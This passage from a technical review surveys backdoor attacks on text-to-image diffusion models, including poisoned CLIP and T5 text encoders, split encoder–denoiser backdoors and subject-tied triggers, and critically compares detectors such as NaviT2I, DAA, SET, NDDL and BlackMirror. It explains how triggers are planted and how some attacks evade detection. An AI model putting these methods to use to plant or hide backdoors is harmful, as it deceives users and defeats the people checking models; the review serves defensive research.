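A trigger based on meaning should also defeat T2IShield's binary search for the trigger. SemBD trains the model to respond normally to fragments such as either half of "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly", so the search would probably classify the full prompt as a false alarm. The study tests detection but not this search.

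### One half in the encoder, one in the denoiser

Some people assemble a generator from parts, such as an encoder that handles anime terms and a denoiser trained on a particular style. In late 2024, *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* introduced CBACT2I, which targets these users. The trigger is still a Cyrillic а or a word such as "McDonald". When it appears, the poisoned encoder changes one vector of the embedding into a fixed signal, which makes the poisoned denoiser generate the target.

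Because of this attack, testers can't assume that a suspicious part contains the whole backdoor. A clean encoder never produces the signal, and a clean denoiser hasn't been trained to respond to it. Testing either poisoned part with a clean version of the other should therefore produce normal pictures.

When the target was a fixed cartoon, the poisoned encoder and denoiser together produced images with a structural similarity to it of about 0.94, where 1 means identical. Replacing the poisoned encoder with a clean one lowered the similarity to 0.11. The study shows sample images for the poisoned encoder with a clean denoiser but gives no figure. It reports that the trigger barely changes the embedding. The similarity between triggered and untriggered versions is 0.93, compared with 0.26 for the poisoned encoder of Struppek and colleagues.

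According to the study, the signal replaces the first vector of the embedding, but in CLIP this vector belongs to the start marker. Later words don't affect that marker's vector, so it is the same for every prompt, with or without a trigger. The attack might work if the numbering starts at the first word and the trigger is in that word, but the study doesn't specify this.

Once someone joins the two halves, splitting the backdoor offers little protection. These are the detectors' F1 scores:

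| Attack and target | FTT | CDA | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBACT2I, fixed picture | 97.5% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Poisoned encoder, whole prompt | 97.6% | 95.2% | 88.5% |
| CBACT2I, style | 14.3% | 13.8% | 16.5% |
| Poisoned encoder, attribute | 15.7% | 13.5% | 17.0% |

The scores depend almost entirely on how much of the picture changes, but the high ones are hard to believe. The test set had 60 triggered prompts among 3,000, so an F1 score of 97.5% allows about three errors in total. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, FTT flagged 9.6% of prompts on the clean model at the same threshold, which would mean about 280 false alarms in this test set.

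### A word that works on one subject

*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) ties each trigger to a subject. Adding the right rare word to "a photo of sunglass" produces a sandwich, but the same word should have no effect in a prompt about something else. To keep it from having an effect there, the attacker also trains the model on unrelated captions that contain the rare word but keep their original pictures. A defender who tries suspicious words one at a time would have to try each with the right subject. With 1,000 candidate words and 500 subjects, there are 500,000 combinations.

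T2IShield's F1 scores for detecting Hydra ranged from 8% to 15% with FTT and from 17% to 32% with CDA, depending on the captions. The study didn't run the detectors on older attacks, so it doesn't show how much worse they do on Hydra.

Its more original experiment tests models that several people alter in turn. Eight attackers, all using the same method, planted up to 500 pairs of subjects and targets in one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Human judges then checked whether triggered prompts produced the target and ordinary prompts produced correct pictures. The comparison included Nightshade, an attack that poisons training data for particular prompts.

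| Attack | Success, 50 pairs | Success, 500 pairs | Ordinary prompts correct, 50 pairs | Ordinary prompts correct, 500 pairs | FID, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 20.11 |
| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% | 21.57 |
| Poisoned encoder | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 22.47 |
| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 21.57 |
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% | 80.92 |
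| VillanDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 23.19 |

The clean model's FID was 18.7. Models attacked with Nightshade and BAGM scored within three points of that but got about four in ten ordinary prompts wrong, so FID again does not reflect most of the damage.

The study attributes the failures to backdoors that change the same weights in conflicting ways. EvilEdit's collapse is consistent with its formula and resembles what Gandikota and colleagues saw when they erased hundreds of artists' styles.

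Some of the figures are unreliable, though. EvilEdit's results are identical for three different caption collections, so they probably come from a single run. VillanDiffusion's 0% success rate conflicts with its high success in other studies. On captions from ImageNet, Hydra's share of correct ordinary pictures rose from 62.5% with 50 pairs to 91.6% with 500, when interference should have lowered it. The judges saw only 100 images per model, and each image had one judge.

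Hydra also remained fairly effective after five other attack methods altered the model. Its success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%.

### Damage and training time

In the test by Chen and colleagues, the sentence pattern succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 97.5% in the original study. It also made images from clean prompts much worse, raising FID from 24.49 to 48.70 and lowering the CLIP score from 26.44 to 15.85. Zhang and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise in FID, from 19.08 to 20.82.

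The later team was presenting a rival attack and may not have tuned this one well. But the original experiments suggest that this attack is easy to tune badly. Triggered sentences made up 40% of the training prompts in the standard setting, and increasing the share to 50% raised FID to 59.8. Longer sentence patterns also tended to do more damage, perhaps because the encoder linked some of their words to the target.

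SemBD's FID was slightly better than the clean model's, but it changed individual pictures more than EvilEdit did, with an LPIPS of 0.33 against 0.19. Hydra depends on a search for rare words that disturb other subjects as little as possible. When random rare words were used instead, the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time, but only 45.3% of ordinary prompts gave correct pictures.

These attacks also take longer than the early ones. The sentence-pattern attack took about 22 minutes to train on A100 processors, mainly because of the loss that trains the model to imitate harmless attention maps. CBACT2I took 63 minutes on an A6000, compared with 28 for an encoder alone and 51 for a denoiser alone under the same settings. An attacker can easily spend an hour on training, so damage to ordinary prompts is the more serious drawback.

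### When users set off the trigger by chance

A trigger that accepts many wordings will also accept some that the attacker didn't intend. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts that omitted or changed part of the trigger scene and counted how often SemBD's target appeared:

| What is missing or different | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Fluttering butterfly quickly moves through the garden" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
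| Action | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0% |
| Place | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two of these | "A kitty is in the garden" | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated scene | "The people at the beach are enjoying watching the kite" | 0% | 0% |

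The study's headline rates of accidental firing are much lower, at 3.04% for version 1.5 and 5.72% for SDXL, but they seem to have been measured on fragments like those the model was trained to ignore. Without that training, the rates were 78% and 81%. Giving it more weight doesn't reliably reduce accidental firing. On SDXL, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 increased accidental firing to 10.3% and lowered the attack's success rate to 72.6%.

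Whether such a trigger stays hidden depends on how many people use the model and what they see. If one prompt in 100,000 describes the scene, a service that makes a million pictures a day will show the target about ten times daily. Someone who asks for a cat and gets an astronaut on Mars will notice. They may reword the prompt and get the astronaut again, which makes the fault easy to reproduce and report. When the trigger is a Cyrillic letter, retyping the prompt usually removes it.

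Users are probably less likely to trigger the sentence pattern by accident because it is rare and slightly unnatural. Most people would write "chased after a butterfly", and the article breaks the pattern. But an attacker then has to get the odd sentence into someone's prompt, as with a homoglyph or Hydra's rare words.

A backdoor that is triggered often is harder to notice when its target is a plausible answer to the prompt. In one CBACT2I example, the trigger is "electric car" and the target is an electric car with a Tesla logo. GPT-4o found the logo in 94 of 100 images. Many users would trigger this backdoor without suspecting anything, which is the aim of covert advertising.

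## 2025–2026: detectors that follow neurons, attention over time and image content

T2IShield and UFID, the detectors of 2024, work best when a trigger controls the whole picture. They often do little better than guessing against backdoors that swap a single object, or that an attacker has trained to keep the attention maps looking normal. Six newer detectors are designed to detect subtler signs. Five read the model's internal state while it processes a prompt, so they need access to the weights. The other, BlackMirror, needs only the prompt and the pictures the model generates.

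### Blanking out one word at a time

Removing the trigger from a prompt changes the picture more than removing an ordinary word usually does. NaviT2I, which Zhai introduced in 2025, checks for this difference by blanking out each word in turn and measuring the change in the network's activations, the outputs of its neurons.

Generating a full picture for every word would take too long, so NaviT2I stops after the first denoising step. Zhai justifies this with a theorem about well-trained denoisers. If σ² is the variance of the remaining noise, the difference between the noise estimates for two prompts is at most a constant times

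exp(−1/(2σ²))

This factor is 0.61 at σ = 1 but only 0.004 at σ = 0.3, so the prompt has little influence once most of the noise is gone. An experiment with 50 denoising steps supports this. When the prompt changed partway through from triggered to harmless, or the reverse, the picture followed the earlier prompt, even if the later one guided more of the steps.

For each word k, NaviT2I calculates

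V_k = change in activations / change in the prompt's embedding

The division keeps a word from looking suspicious just because it contributes a lot of meaning. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the V values below the 75th percentile.

Suppose EvilEdit has tied "beautiful cat" to a zebra, and a user types "a beautiful cat on a wooden bench under a red umbrella". NaviT2I skips very common words such as "a" and "under", which leaves six. It runs the text encoder and the first denoising step seven times from the same noise, once with the full prompt and once with each of the six words replaced by padding. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation:

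| Word blanked out | Change in activations | Change in embedding | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| cat | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| wooden | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| bench | 7.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| red | 3.6 | 4 | 0.9 |
| umbrella | 6.6 | 6 | 1.1 |

Blanking out either "beautiful" or "cat" disables the trigger, so both have a high V. Both values are above the 75th percentile, 2.55, so they are left out of the average. The other four average 1.0, and the score is 4.0. NaviT2I sets its threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the mean score of clean prompts. If clean prompts average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 1.98, so NaviT2I flags the prompt.

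Without "wooden" and "red", the trigger would make up half of the remaining words. The percentile would then exclude only "beautiful", and the high value for "cat" would raise the average to 1.8. The score would drop to 2.3, barely above the threshold. Multi-word triggers are therefore probably harder to detect in short prompts.

Zhai tested NaviT2I on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its AUC was at least 0.97 for six of them, including the poisoned encoder and VillanDiffusion, 0.90 for BadT2I with the trigger "I like this photo.", and 0.86 for EvilEdit. Its average accuracy was 89.3%, but it classified only 71.7% of prompts correctly for EvilEdit.

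If the scores of clean prompts follow a normal curve, a threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the mean flags 11.5% of them. *BlackMirror* measured a similar average false-alarm rate for NaviT2I, 9.3%. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, NaviT2I would raise about 110 false alarms for each trigger it caught. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. NaviT2I takes longer as the number of words increases, and for a very long prompt it could take as long as generating the picture.

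### Attention that stays on the end marker

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is by the four researchers who built both T2IShield and the sentence-pattern attack. Their detector, DAA, examines how attention maps change from one denoising step to the next, whereas T2IShield averaged the maps over all steps.

It concentrates on the end marker, whose vector summarises the prompt because it can draw on every word before it. With a harmless prompt, attention soon moves from this marker to the individual words. With a triggered prompt the shift is slower. The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, measures this as

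score = Σ over steps (change in the end marker's map − average change in the other tokens' maps)

where each change is the norm of the difference between two consecutive maps. If the end marker's map changes by 0.010 at a step and the others by 0.012 on average, that step adds −0.002. Low scores are suspicious. The choice of token matters a great deal, since the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when the researchers used the start marker instead.

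The other version, DAA-S, treats the maps as a network in which similar maps influence each other more strongly. It solves the equation

dx/dt = Fx + cAx

where x holds one state per token, F determines how quickly each state decays, A contains the similarities between maps, and c is the strength of the influence. It then compares the end marker's state with the others, much as DAA-I compares maps. The researchers prove that this system settles down over time. The proof concerns the calculation and doesn't show that triggered prompts will differ from harmless ones.

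They tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the target:

| Attack | DAA-S, AUC | DAA-S, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder | 1.00 | 99.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.99 | 96.5% |
| EvilEdit | 0.80 | 74.8% |
| Sentence pattern | 0.98 | 66.7% |
| BadT2I, object swap | 0.61 | 60.5% |

For the sentence pattern, DAA-S has a high AUC but a poor F1 score. It ranks most triggered prompts as more suspicious than harmless ones, but it uses the same threshold for every attack, and that threshold is poorly suited to this one. Raising c from 1 to 5 increased the F1 score for the sentence pattern to 80.3% but lowered it for EvilEdit to 70.8%.

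The researchers chose the threshold using examples of all five attacks, which a real defender wouldn't have. They also tried tuning DAA-S on one attack at a time. When they tuned it only on the poisoned encoder, its average AUC over all five attacks was 0.90, slightly higher than when they used the full set. A defender might therefore be able to tune it on an old, well-known backdoor, though tuning on some of the other attacks worked less well.

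DAA needs only the first five or six denoising steps. On an RTX 4090, DAA-I took 0.32 seconds per prompt and DAA-S took 0.41, about a tenth of the time T2IShield took on the same card. Unlike NaviT2I, DAA runs each prompt only once, so the number of denoising steps doesn't grow with prompt length. With the poisoned encoder, detection improved as prompts got longer.

### Comparing "beautiful cat" with "cat"

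EvilEdit gives "beautiful cat" the keys and values of a zebra. GrainPS checks for this kind of change directly. Xu, Zhong and colleagues observe in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025) that an adjective normally changes a noun's keys and values only a little. In a clean model, the keys and values for "beautiful cat" are close to those for "cat", but in a model with the backdoor they are far apart.

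GrainPS uses a grammar tool to find the nouns in a prompt that name objects, then pairs every word with each of them. For each pair, it computes

score = similarity in cross-attention − similarity according to BERT

Both terms compare the pair with the object word alone. BERT, a separate language model, shows how much the added word ought to change the meaning. Suppose "motorcycle store" has a similarity to "store" of 0.5 in cross-attention and 0.7 in BERT. The score is −0.2, which is above the threshold of −0.29, so the pair passes. If a backdoor lowers the cross-attention similarity of "beautiful cat" and "cat" to 0.4 while BERT gives 0.95, the score is −0.55, and "beautiful" becomes suspicious. (These similarities are again invented.)

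GrainPS needs more than a single low score to flag a prompt. It counts how many objects a word affects in this way, with neighbouring words counting double, and compares the total with a limit of 2. In a test of whether GrainPS named the right trigger word, removing this rule lowered the F1 score for EvilEdit from 83.6% to 73.7%, while removing BERT alone lowered it to 79.4%.

Xu and colleagues trained six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of four attacks and tested each with 300 harmless and 300 triggered prompts. GrainPS caught 94.5% of triggered prompts for the poisoned encoder, 92% for VillanDiffusion, 86.9% for personalization and 90.6% for EvilEdit. Judging by its precision, it flagged about 1%, 6%, 9% and 17% of harmless prompts, respectively.

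GrainPS reportedly takes 11.8 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.1 for T2IShield. This is surprisingly long, because GrainPS needs only the text encoder, the key and value matrices and BERT, and never runs the denoiser. A better implementation could probably be much faster.

GrainPS tests words in pairs, so it is likely to miss a trigger that needs three or more words. It may also miss some backdoors trained into the whole denoiser, because these don't have to change the keys and values much.

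### Turning attention up and down

In April 2026, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* proposed disturbing the model to see how it responds. The detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

output = softmax(λQKᵀ/√d) V

A small λ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a large λ concentrates it on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a location in the picture has scores of 1 and 0 for two tokens, which gives attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With λ = 0.2, the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. If the tokens' values are 1 and 0, the output drops from 0.73 to 0.55. If a backdoor has made the values more alike, say 1 and 0.8, the output only drops from 0.95 to 0.91. Other backdoors may increase the response, so SET checks for responses that are unusually small or unusually large.

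The paper also includes a theorem that harmless and triggered prompts respond differently on average to values of λ close to 1 if their sensitivities to λ differ. The theorem doesn't show that a backdoor makes the sensitivities differ, so it assumes most of what it needs to prove. It also doesn't cover SET's factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, which are far from 1.

For each factor, SET runs the first five denoising steps and measures how far the cross-attention outputs move from their normal values. Including the undisturbed run, SET takes 30 denoising steps per prompt, compared with 50 for a whole picture and about seven for NaviT2I on a typical caption. A small network learns from 1,000 clean prompts, without needing examples of backdoors, to map their responses into a compact ball. SET flags any prompt whose response falls outside it.

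On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET classified 97.9% of prompts correctly for the poisoned encoder, 96.9% for VillanDiffusion and 99.3% for BadT2I, but only 65.1% for EvilEdit and 64.9% for the sentence pattern. Its average AUC over the five attacks was 0.95.

SET's results depend heavily on its settings:

| Change to SET | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| 800 clean training prompts | 0.62 |
| 1,200 clean training prompts | 0.45 |
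| First three denoising steps only | 0.42 |
| First seven denoising steps | 0.68 |
| No scaling of self-attention | 0.34 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores triggered prompts as more normal than harmless ones. The paper suggests that extra clean prompts can add variety and so enlarge the ball. But adding 200 similar prompts shouldn't make a stable detector worse than guessing. Either the training varies a lot from run to run, or the chosen settings happen to suit these five attacks. A defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't tell which settings to use.

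### Learning how clean generation proceeds

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, from September 2026, presents NDDL, a detector that is also trained only on clean prompts but follows the whole denoising process. It summarises the model's state at each step by measuring properties of the attention weights, the noisy image and the predicted noise, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the noisy image contains.

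A small network learns to predict how the measurements change between steps. For a new prompt, NDDL compares the network's predictions with the actual changes. It averages the errors over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the score. If three windows have average errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.9. Averaging all three would give 0.47 and partly hide the disturbance.

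According to the paper, this works if δ > 2η, where η is the largest error the network makes in predicting normal changes and δ is the size of the extra change the trigger causes. The error is at most η for a clean prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one, so under this condition the two can't overlap. The argument assumes the network stays equally accurate in states the trigger has already altered, although it wasn't trained on any.

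In its own tests, NDDL had the most consistent results of the six detectors. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, it classified 99% of prompts correctly for BadT2I, 98.5% for EvilEdit, 98.2% for both MasqLoRA and the poisoned encoder, and 96.8% for STEBA. The EvilEdit result means 30 errors in 2,000 prompts, so NDDL falsely flagged at most 3% of the harmless prompts. On SDXL, its accuracy was at least 97% for every attack.

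NDDL locates the trigger by replacing each word with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and checking whether the score falls. It identified the complete trigger for 98.8% of prompts with a single-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a sentence trigger. T2IShield's search did worse on both types.

Some of these results are puzzling. On BadT2I, NDDL's accuracy was 63.5% with only the attention measurements, 59.5% with only those of the noisy image and 58.7% with only those of the noise, but 99% with all three. Weak signals can complement each other, but rarely this well. The AUC is also within about one percentage point of the accuracy for every detector and attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas in other studies the two often differ by ten points or more. Perhaps the team calculated the AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores.

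NDDL also worked best with steps 16 to 30 and worst with steps 1 to 15, while NaviT2I, DAA and SET all rely on the first few steps. These findings may be compatible. NaviT2I compares versions of one prompt that start from the same noise, so even a small early difference stands out. NDDL compares a prompt with the general pattern of clean generation, and the trigger may need more steps to move the image away from that pattern. To use steps 16 to 30, NDDL has to run more than half of the denoising process before it can judge a prompt.

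### Checking the picture against the prompt

*BlackMirror*, published in March 2026, describes a detector that checks generated images for content not specified in the prompt and for specified content that is missing. It then tests whether the mismatch persists when the prompt changes.

With the same prompt as before, "a beautiful cat on a wooden bench under a red umbrella", EvilEdit's model might draw a zebra on a bench, with an umbrella and a tree. BlackMirror proceeds as follows:

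- A language model lists the objects in the prompt: cat, bench, umbrella.
- A model that can describe images lists the objects in the picture several times. BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists: zebra, bench, umbrella, tree.
- The bench and the umbrella are in both lists, so BlackMirror treats them as safe. The zebra and the tree are new, and the cat is missing.
- It removes safe objects at random to make variants such as "a beautiful cat on a wooden bench" and "a beautiful cat", and generates five more pictures.
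- It asks the image model whether each picture contains a zebra, a tree and a cat, and records the probability of "yes".

If the tree appears in two of the five pictures, its average probability of "yes" is about 0.4, so BlackMirror treats it as chance. If every picture clearly shows a zebra, the average is close to 1. For missing objects, BlackMirror averages the probability of "no" instead. It flags the prompt when any average exceeds 0.999, so one slightly uncertain answer can prevent a flag. With four probabilities of 1 and one of 0.99, the average is 0.998, and the zebra does not trigger a flag. BlackMirror might still flag the prompt because the cat is missing from all five pictures.

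BlackMirror runs similar checks for added patches and changed styles. The paper compares it with NaviT2I on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Attack | BlackMirror: triggers caught | BlackMirror: false alarms | NaviT2I: triggers caught | NaviT2I: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder, whole prompt | 100% | 4% | 94% | 10% |
| Poisoned encoder, attribute | 100% | 20% | 86% | 8% |
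| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 28% | 88% | 14% |
| Personalization | 96% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| EvilEdit | 86% | 10% | 62% | 18% |
| BadT2I, object | 90% | 14% | 80% | 4% |
| BadT2I, patch | 96% | 16% | 92% | 6% |
| BadT2I, style | 96% | 28% | 84% | 6% |

BlackMirror caught more triggers in every case but usually raised more false alarms, with an average false-alarm rate of 15%. The paper's text gives a rate below 5% for attacks that replace objects, which contradicts its results for EvilEdit and BadT2I.

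The figures are also imprecise. They are consistent with test sets of only 50 prompts per attack, although the paper describes sets of 200. For EvilEdit, for example, they match a detector that caught 18 of 21 triggered prompts and flagged 3 of 29 harmless ones. The split may be uneven because the team counted triggered prompts as harmless when the attack failed.

Without the five extra pictures, the average false-alarm rate was 93%, since almost every picture contains something its prompt didn't mention. The extra pictures remove mismatches that vary from picture to picture, but some harmless mismatches are stable. For example, a model will nearly always add waves when the prompt mentions a surfer. Stable additions like this probably cause many of the remaining false alarms.

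BlackMirror is slow because it generates six pictures per prompt. At about eight seconds per picture, the speed Zhai measured for UFID on an RTX 3090, generating them would take some 50 seconds, plus the time for the questions. A service could avoid most of this work by checking only a sample of prompts, since it would already learn a good deal about the backdoor from a flagged prompt and the name of the unexpected object.

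### The same detectors in different tests

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* tested SET, DAA, NaviT2I and the two older detectors on the same five attacks. The table gives the AUCs from that test. For DAA and NaviT2I, it also gives the figures from their own papers in brackets. Some values of 1.00 are rounded up.

| Detector | Poisoned encoder | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Sentence pattern |
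|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| UFID | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| DAA-I | 0.84 (0.98) | 0.75 (0.99) | 0.88 (0.60) | 0.79 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.95) |
| DAA-S | 0.96 (1.00) | 0.82 (0.99) | 0.97 (0.61) | 0.77 (0.80) | 0.78 (0.98) |
| NaviT2I | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 1.00 (0.90–0.97) | 0.71 (0.86) | 0.55 (–) |
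| SET | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

DAA did clearly better in its own paper on VillanDiffusion and the sentence pattern, and NaviT2I did better on EvilEdit. The figures for SET, GrainPS, NDDL and BlackMirror in this section are all self-reported, so they may be similarly favourable. *BlackMirror* lists results for GrainPS, but the false-alarm rates exactly match those implied by the precision and recall that Xu and colleagues published, so they were evidently copied.

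The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap for EvilEdit. Zhai and the DAA team kept only triggered prompts that produced the target, but the later comparison describes no such selection. EvilEdit often fails on varied prompts, so many of its "triggered" prompts may have produced ordinary pictures of cats, which no detector should flag. This doesn't explain why *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reports 0.96 for NaviT2I on EvilEdit, higher than the score in NaviT2I's own paper. The same study reports 0.89 for NaviT2I on the poisoned encoder, where the other two tests gave almost 1.

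On BadT2I, DAA-S instead scored higher in the later test, at 0.97 compared with 0.61 in its own paper. The DAA paper used a backdoor that swaps objects. The description of the attacks in the later test doesn't specify the target, but T2IShield's CDA also rose from 0.50 to 1.00, so the backdoor there was probably easier to detect. A score on "BadT2I" therefore means little unless the target is known.

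EvilEdit is the only one of the five attacks on which every detector in the table scores below 0.9. It changes one object and leaves the rest of the picture and most of the attention maps unchanged. GrainPS and NDDL report much better results on it, and an independent test of either would be valuable.

### Triggers made of grammar or meaning

Of the six newer detectors, only DAA, SET and NaviT2I have results above for the sentence-pattern attack, whose trigger is the order of word classes in a prompt. NaviT2I did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 and an accuracy of 52%, because blanking out almost any important word breaks the pattern and switches off the backdoor, so all the words have a high V. Dividing the largest V by the average of the others therefore gives an unremarkable score.

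Zhai had tried a related trigger, prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible, using BadT2I's method to train it into the denoiser. The target appeared in only 28.5% of pictures from triggered prompts and 16.3% of those from harmless prompts, so there was no working backdoor to detect. He suggested that cross-attention might be too simple to pick up such features. But SemBD uses the meaning of a whole scene as its trigger and works through cross-attention's key and value matrices. Cross-attention can evidently respond to meaning, then, though not necessarily to style.

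SET had the best AUC for the sentence pattern in the shared test, 0.93, but its threshold gave an accuracy of only 64.9%. DAA-S had an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 48.6%. None of the detectors in that test gave reliable yes-or-no answers. The AUC values may also be misleading, because the description of the test prompts doesn't cover this attack. If the harmless prompts were ordinary captions and the triggered ones shared one rare pattern, a detector could have learned to recognise unusual sentences instead of the backdoor. DAA's own test was fairer in this respect. In its example, the harmless prompt, "The child drew on big paper at table", reorders the words of the triggered one, "The child at table drew on big paper".

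T2IShield's CDA scored 0.06 on the sentence pattern, which is far from random, since reversing its verdicts would give 0.94. The training that disguises this backdoor's attention maps may have made them look more normal than those of harmless prompts. A defender could exploit this only if they knew to reverse the verdicts.

None of these comparisons includes SemBD. NaviT2I would probably struggle to detect it for the same reason as with the sentence pattern, since SemBD's training makes the model ignore incomplete versions of the scene. GrainPS would break the scene into pairs of words and lose the trigger. BlackMirror may have a better chance of detecting it. If a prompt about a cat and a butterfly produces an astronaut on a horse, the prompt and image share no objects, so BlackMirror removes nothing and reruns the full prompt. The astronaut then appears every time. But if the target image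 also included a butterfly, BlackMirror would treat the butterfly as safe and might delete it from the prompt, which would usually disable the backdoor and make the astronaut look like an accident.

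## 2025–2026: backdoors in newer generators with several text encoders

Most of the tests so far used Stable Diffusion 1.x. Many newer generators have several text encoders, so clean ones may outweigh a poisoned one. Many also lack separate cross-attention layers. Backdoors still work in these models, although replacing a whole picture now takes a larger attack than swapping one object.

### Three encoders and joint attention

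Stable Diffusion 3 encodes each prompt with three text encoders. CLIP-L, the encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.x, has 123 million parameters, and the larger CLIP-G has 695 million. T5-XXL, a Google model trained only on text, has about 4.8 billion, or 85% of the three encoders' combined parameters. SDXL uses the two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.1 uses CLIP-L and T5-XXL.

These designs use their text encoders in different ways. Stable Diffusion 3 joins the two CLIP vectors for each token end to end and adds T5's vectors as further positions. It also gives the denoiser a summary vector made from the CLIP encoders' end markers. FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for the summary vector.

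Both models have a transformer as their denoiser, and it handles text and image in joint attention. If h stands for the text positions and z for the image positions, each layer computes queries, keys and values for both, stacks them and calculates

output = softmax([Q_h; Q_z][K_h; K_z]ᵀ/√d) [V_h; V_z]

In cross-attention, image locations attend to text vectors that stay fixed. Joint attention also lets text positions attend to the image, so the text vectors change from layer to layer and from one denoising step to the next.

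### Seven ways to poison three encoders

In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues asked how many of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders an attacker has to poison. They trained a poisoned copy of each encoder separately, using a Cyrillic о as the trigger and the teacher–student losses of Struppek and colleagues, then combined poisoned and clean encoders in all seven possible ways.

They tried four kinds of target. The first replaced the whole picture with one of five scenes, such as a white teapot. The second turned a dog into one of five other objects, the third added one of four styles, and the fourth changed "pointing" to "holding", "touching" or "kissing" in prompts about a person and an animal. The table shows the smallest set of encoders that they consider sufficient for each:

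| Target | Encoders needed | Parameters trained | Success | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | CLIP-G | 695 million | 100% | 100% |
| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 818 million | 99.6% | 100% |
| Action | Both CLIP encoders | 818 million | 76% | 76% |
| Whole picture | All three | 5,584 million | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Poisoning only the two CLIP encoders replaced the whole picture 70% of the time, and poisoning any single encoder was not enough. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing the whole picture requires poisoning all three encoders. But they also report that pairs that included T5 did well, and show those results only in a bar chart. An attacker might therefore be able to leave one CLIP encoder clean, though this would save at most 12% of the parameters.

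T5 may be important for this target because its encoder passes information both ways, so a poisoned T5 can change every position, while a trigger in CLIP can't affect the words before it. This would also explain why poisoning only the CLIP encoders failed in three out of ten cases, since the trigger was in a randomly chosen word.

The object test was easier for the backdoor than it looks, because the Cyrillic letter was always in the word "dog" itself. The clean encoders also received the misspelled word and probably gave the denoiser only a weak signal for a dog, as with "Big Ben" in the homoglyph study. When the trigger was in a random word of the caption, the clean encoders could still encode most of the scene. A test with the trigger elsewhere in the prompt would show whether CLIP-G can override two clean encoders that correctly encode "dog".

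### What the clean model's scores measure

Chen and colleagues ran small tests, using 50 MS-COCO captions for whole pictures and styles, and simple prompts written by ChatGPT, such as "a dog on the sofa", for objects and actions. With 50 images, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The difference between 70% and 98% is too large to be chance.

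The unmodified model's scores are harder to interpret because the study doesn't say how they were calculated. Its success rate is 0% for every target, as expected if it received triggered prompts. But its images have a CLIP score of 30.61 with the whole-picture targets, slightly higher than the backdoored model's 29.77. If both models had received the same triggered prompts, this would mean the backdoor made the pictures less like the target. More likely, the clean model's CLIP score comes from giving it the target prompt directly, as Struppek and colleagues did in one comparison.

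The 0% is also doubtful for actions. The evaluation used BLIP to check whether the person was, for example, touching the animal. A picture of a boy pointing at a dog will sometimes show him touching it, so a clean model's images should occasionally count as successes. The 0% may therefore have been assumed rather than measured, and part of the 76% may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that actions are harder because the denoiser determines much of how figures interact. The CLIP scores offer some support, at 23.19 for the backdoored model and 23.18 for the clean one. If the clean model did receive the target prompts, the backdoor depicts the action about as well as a direct request does. Stable Diffusion 3 may be poor at drawing a boy kissing a dog, or BLIP may be poor at recognising it.

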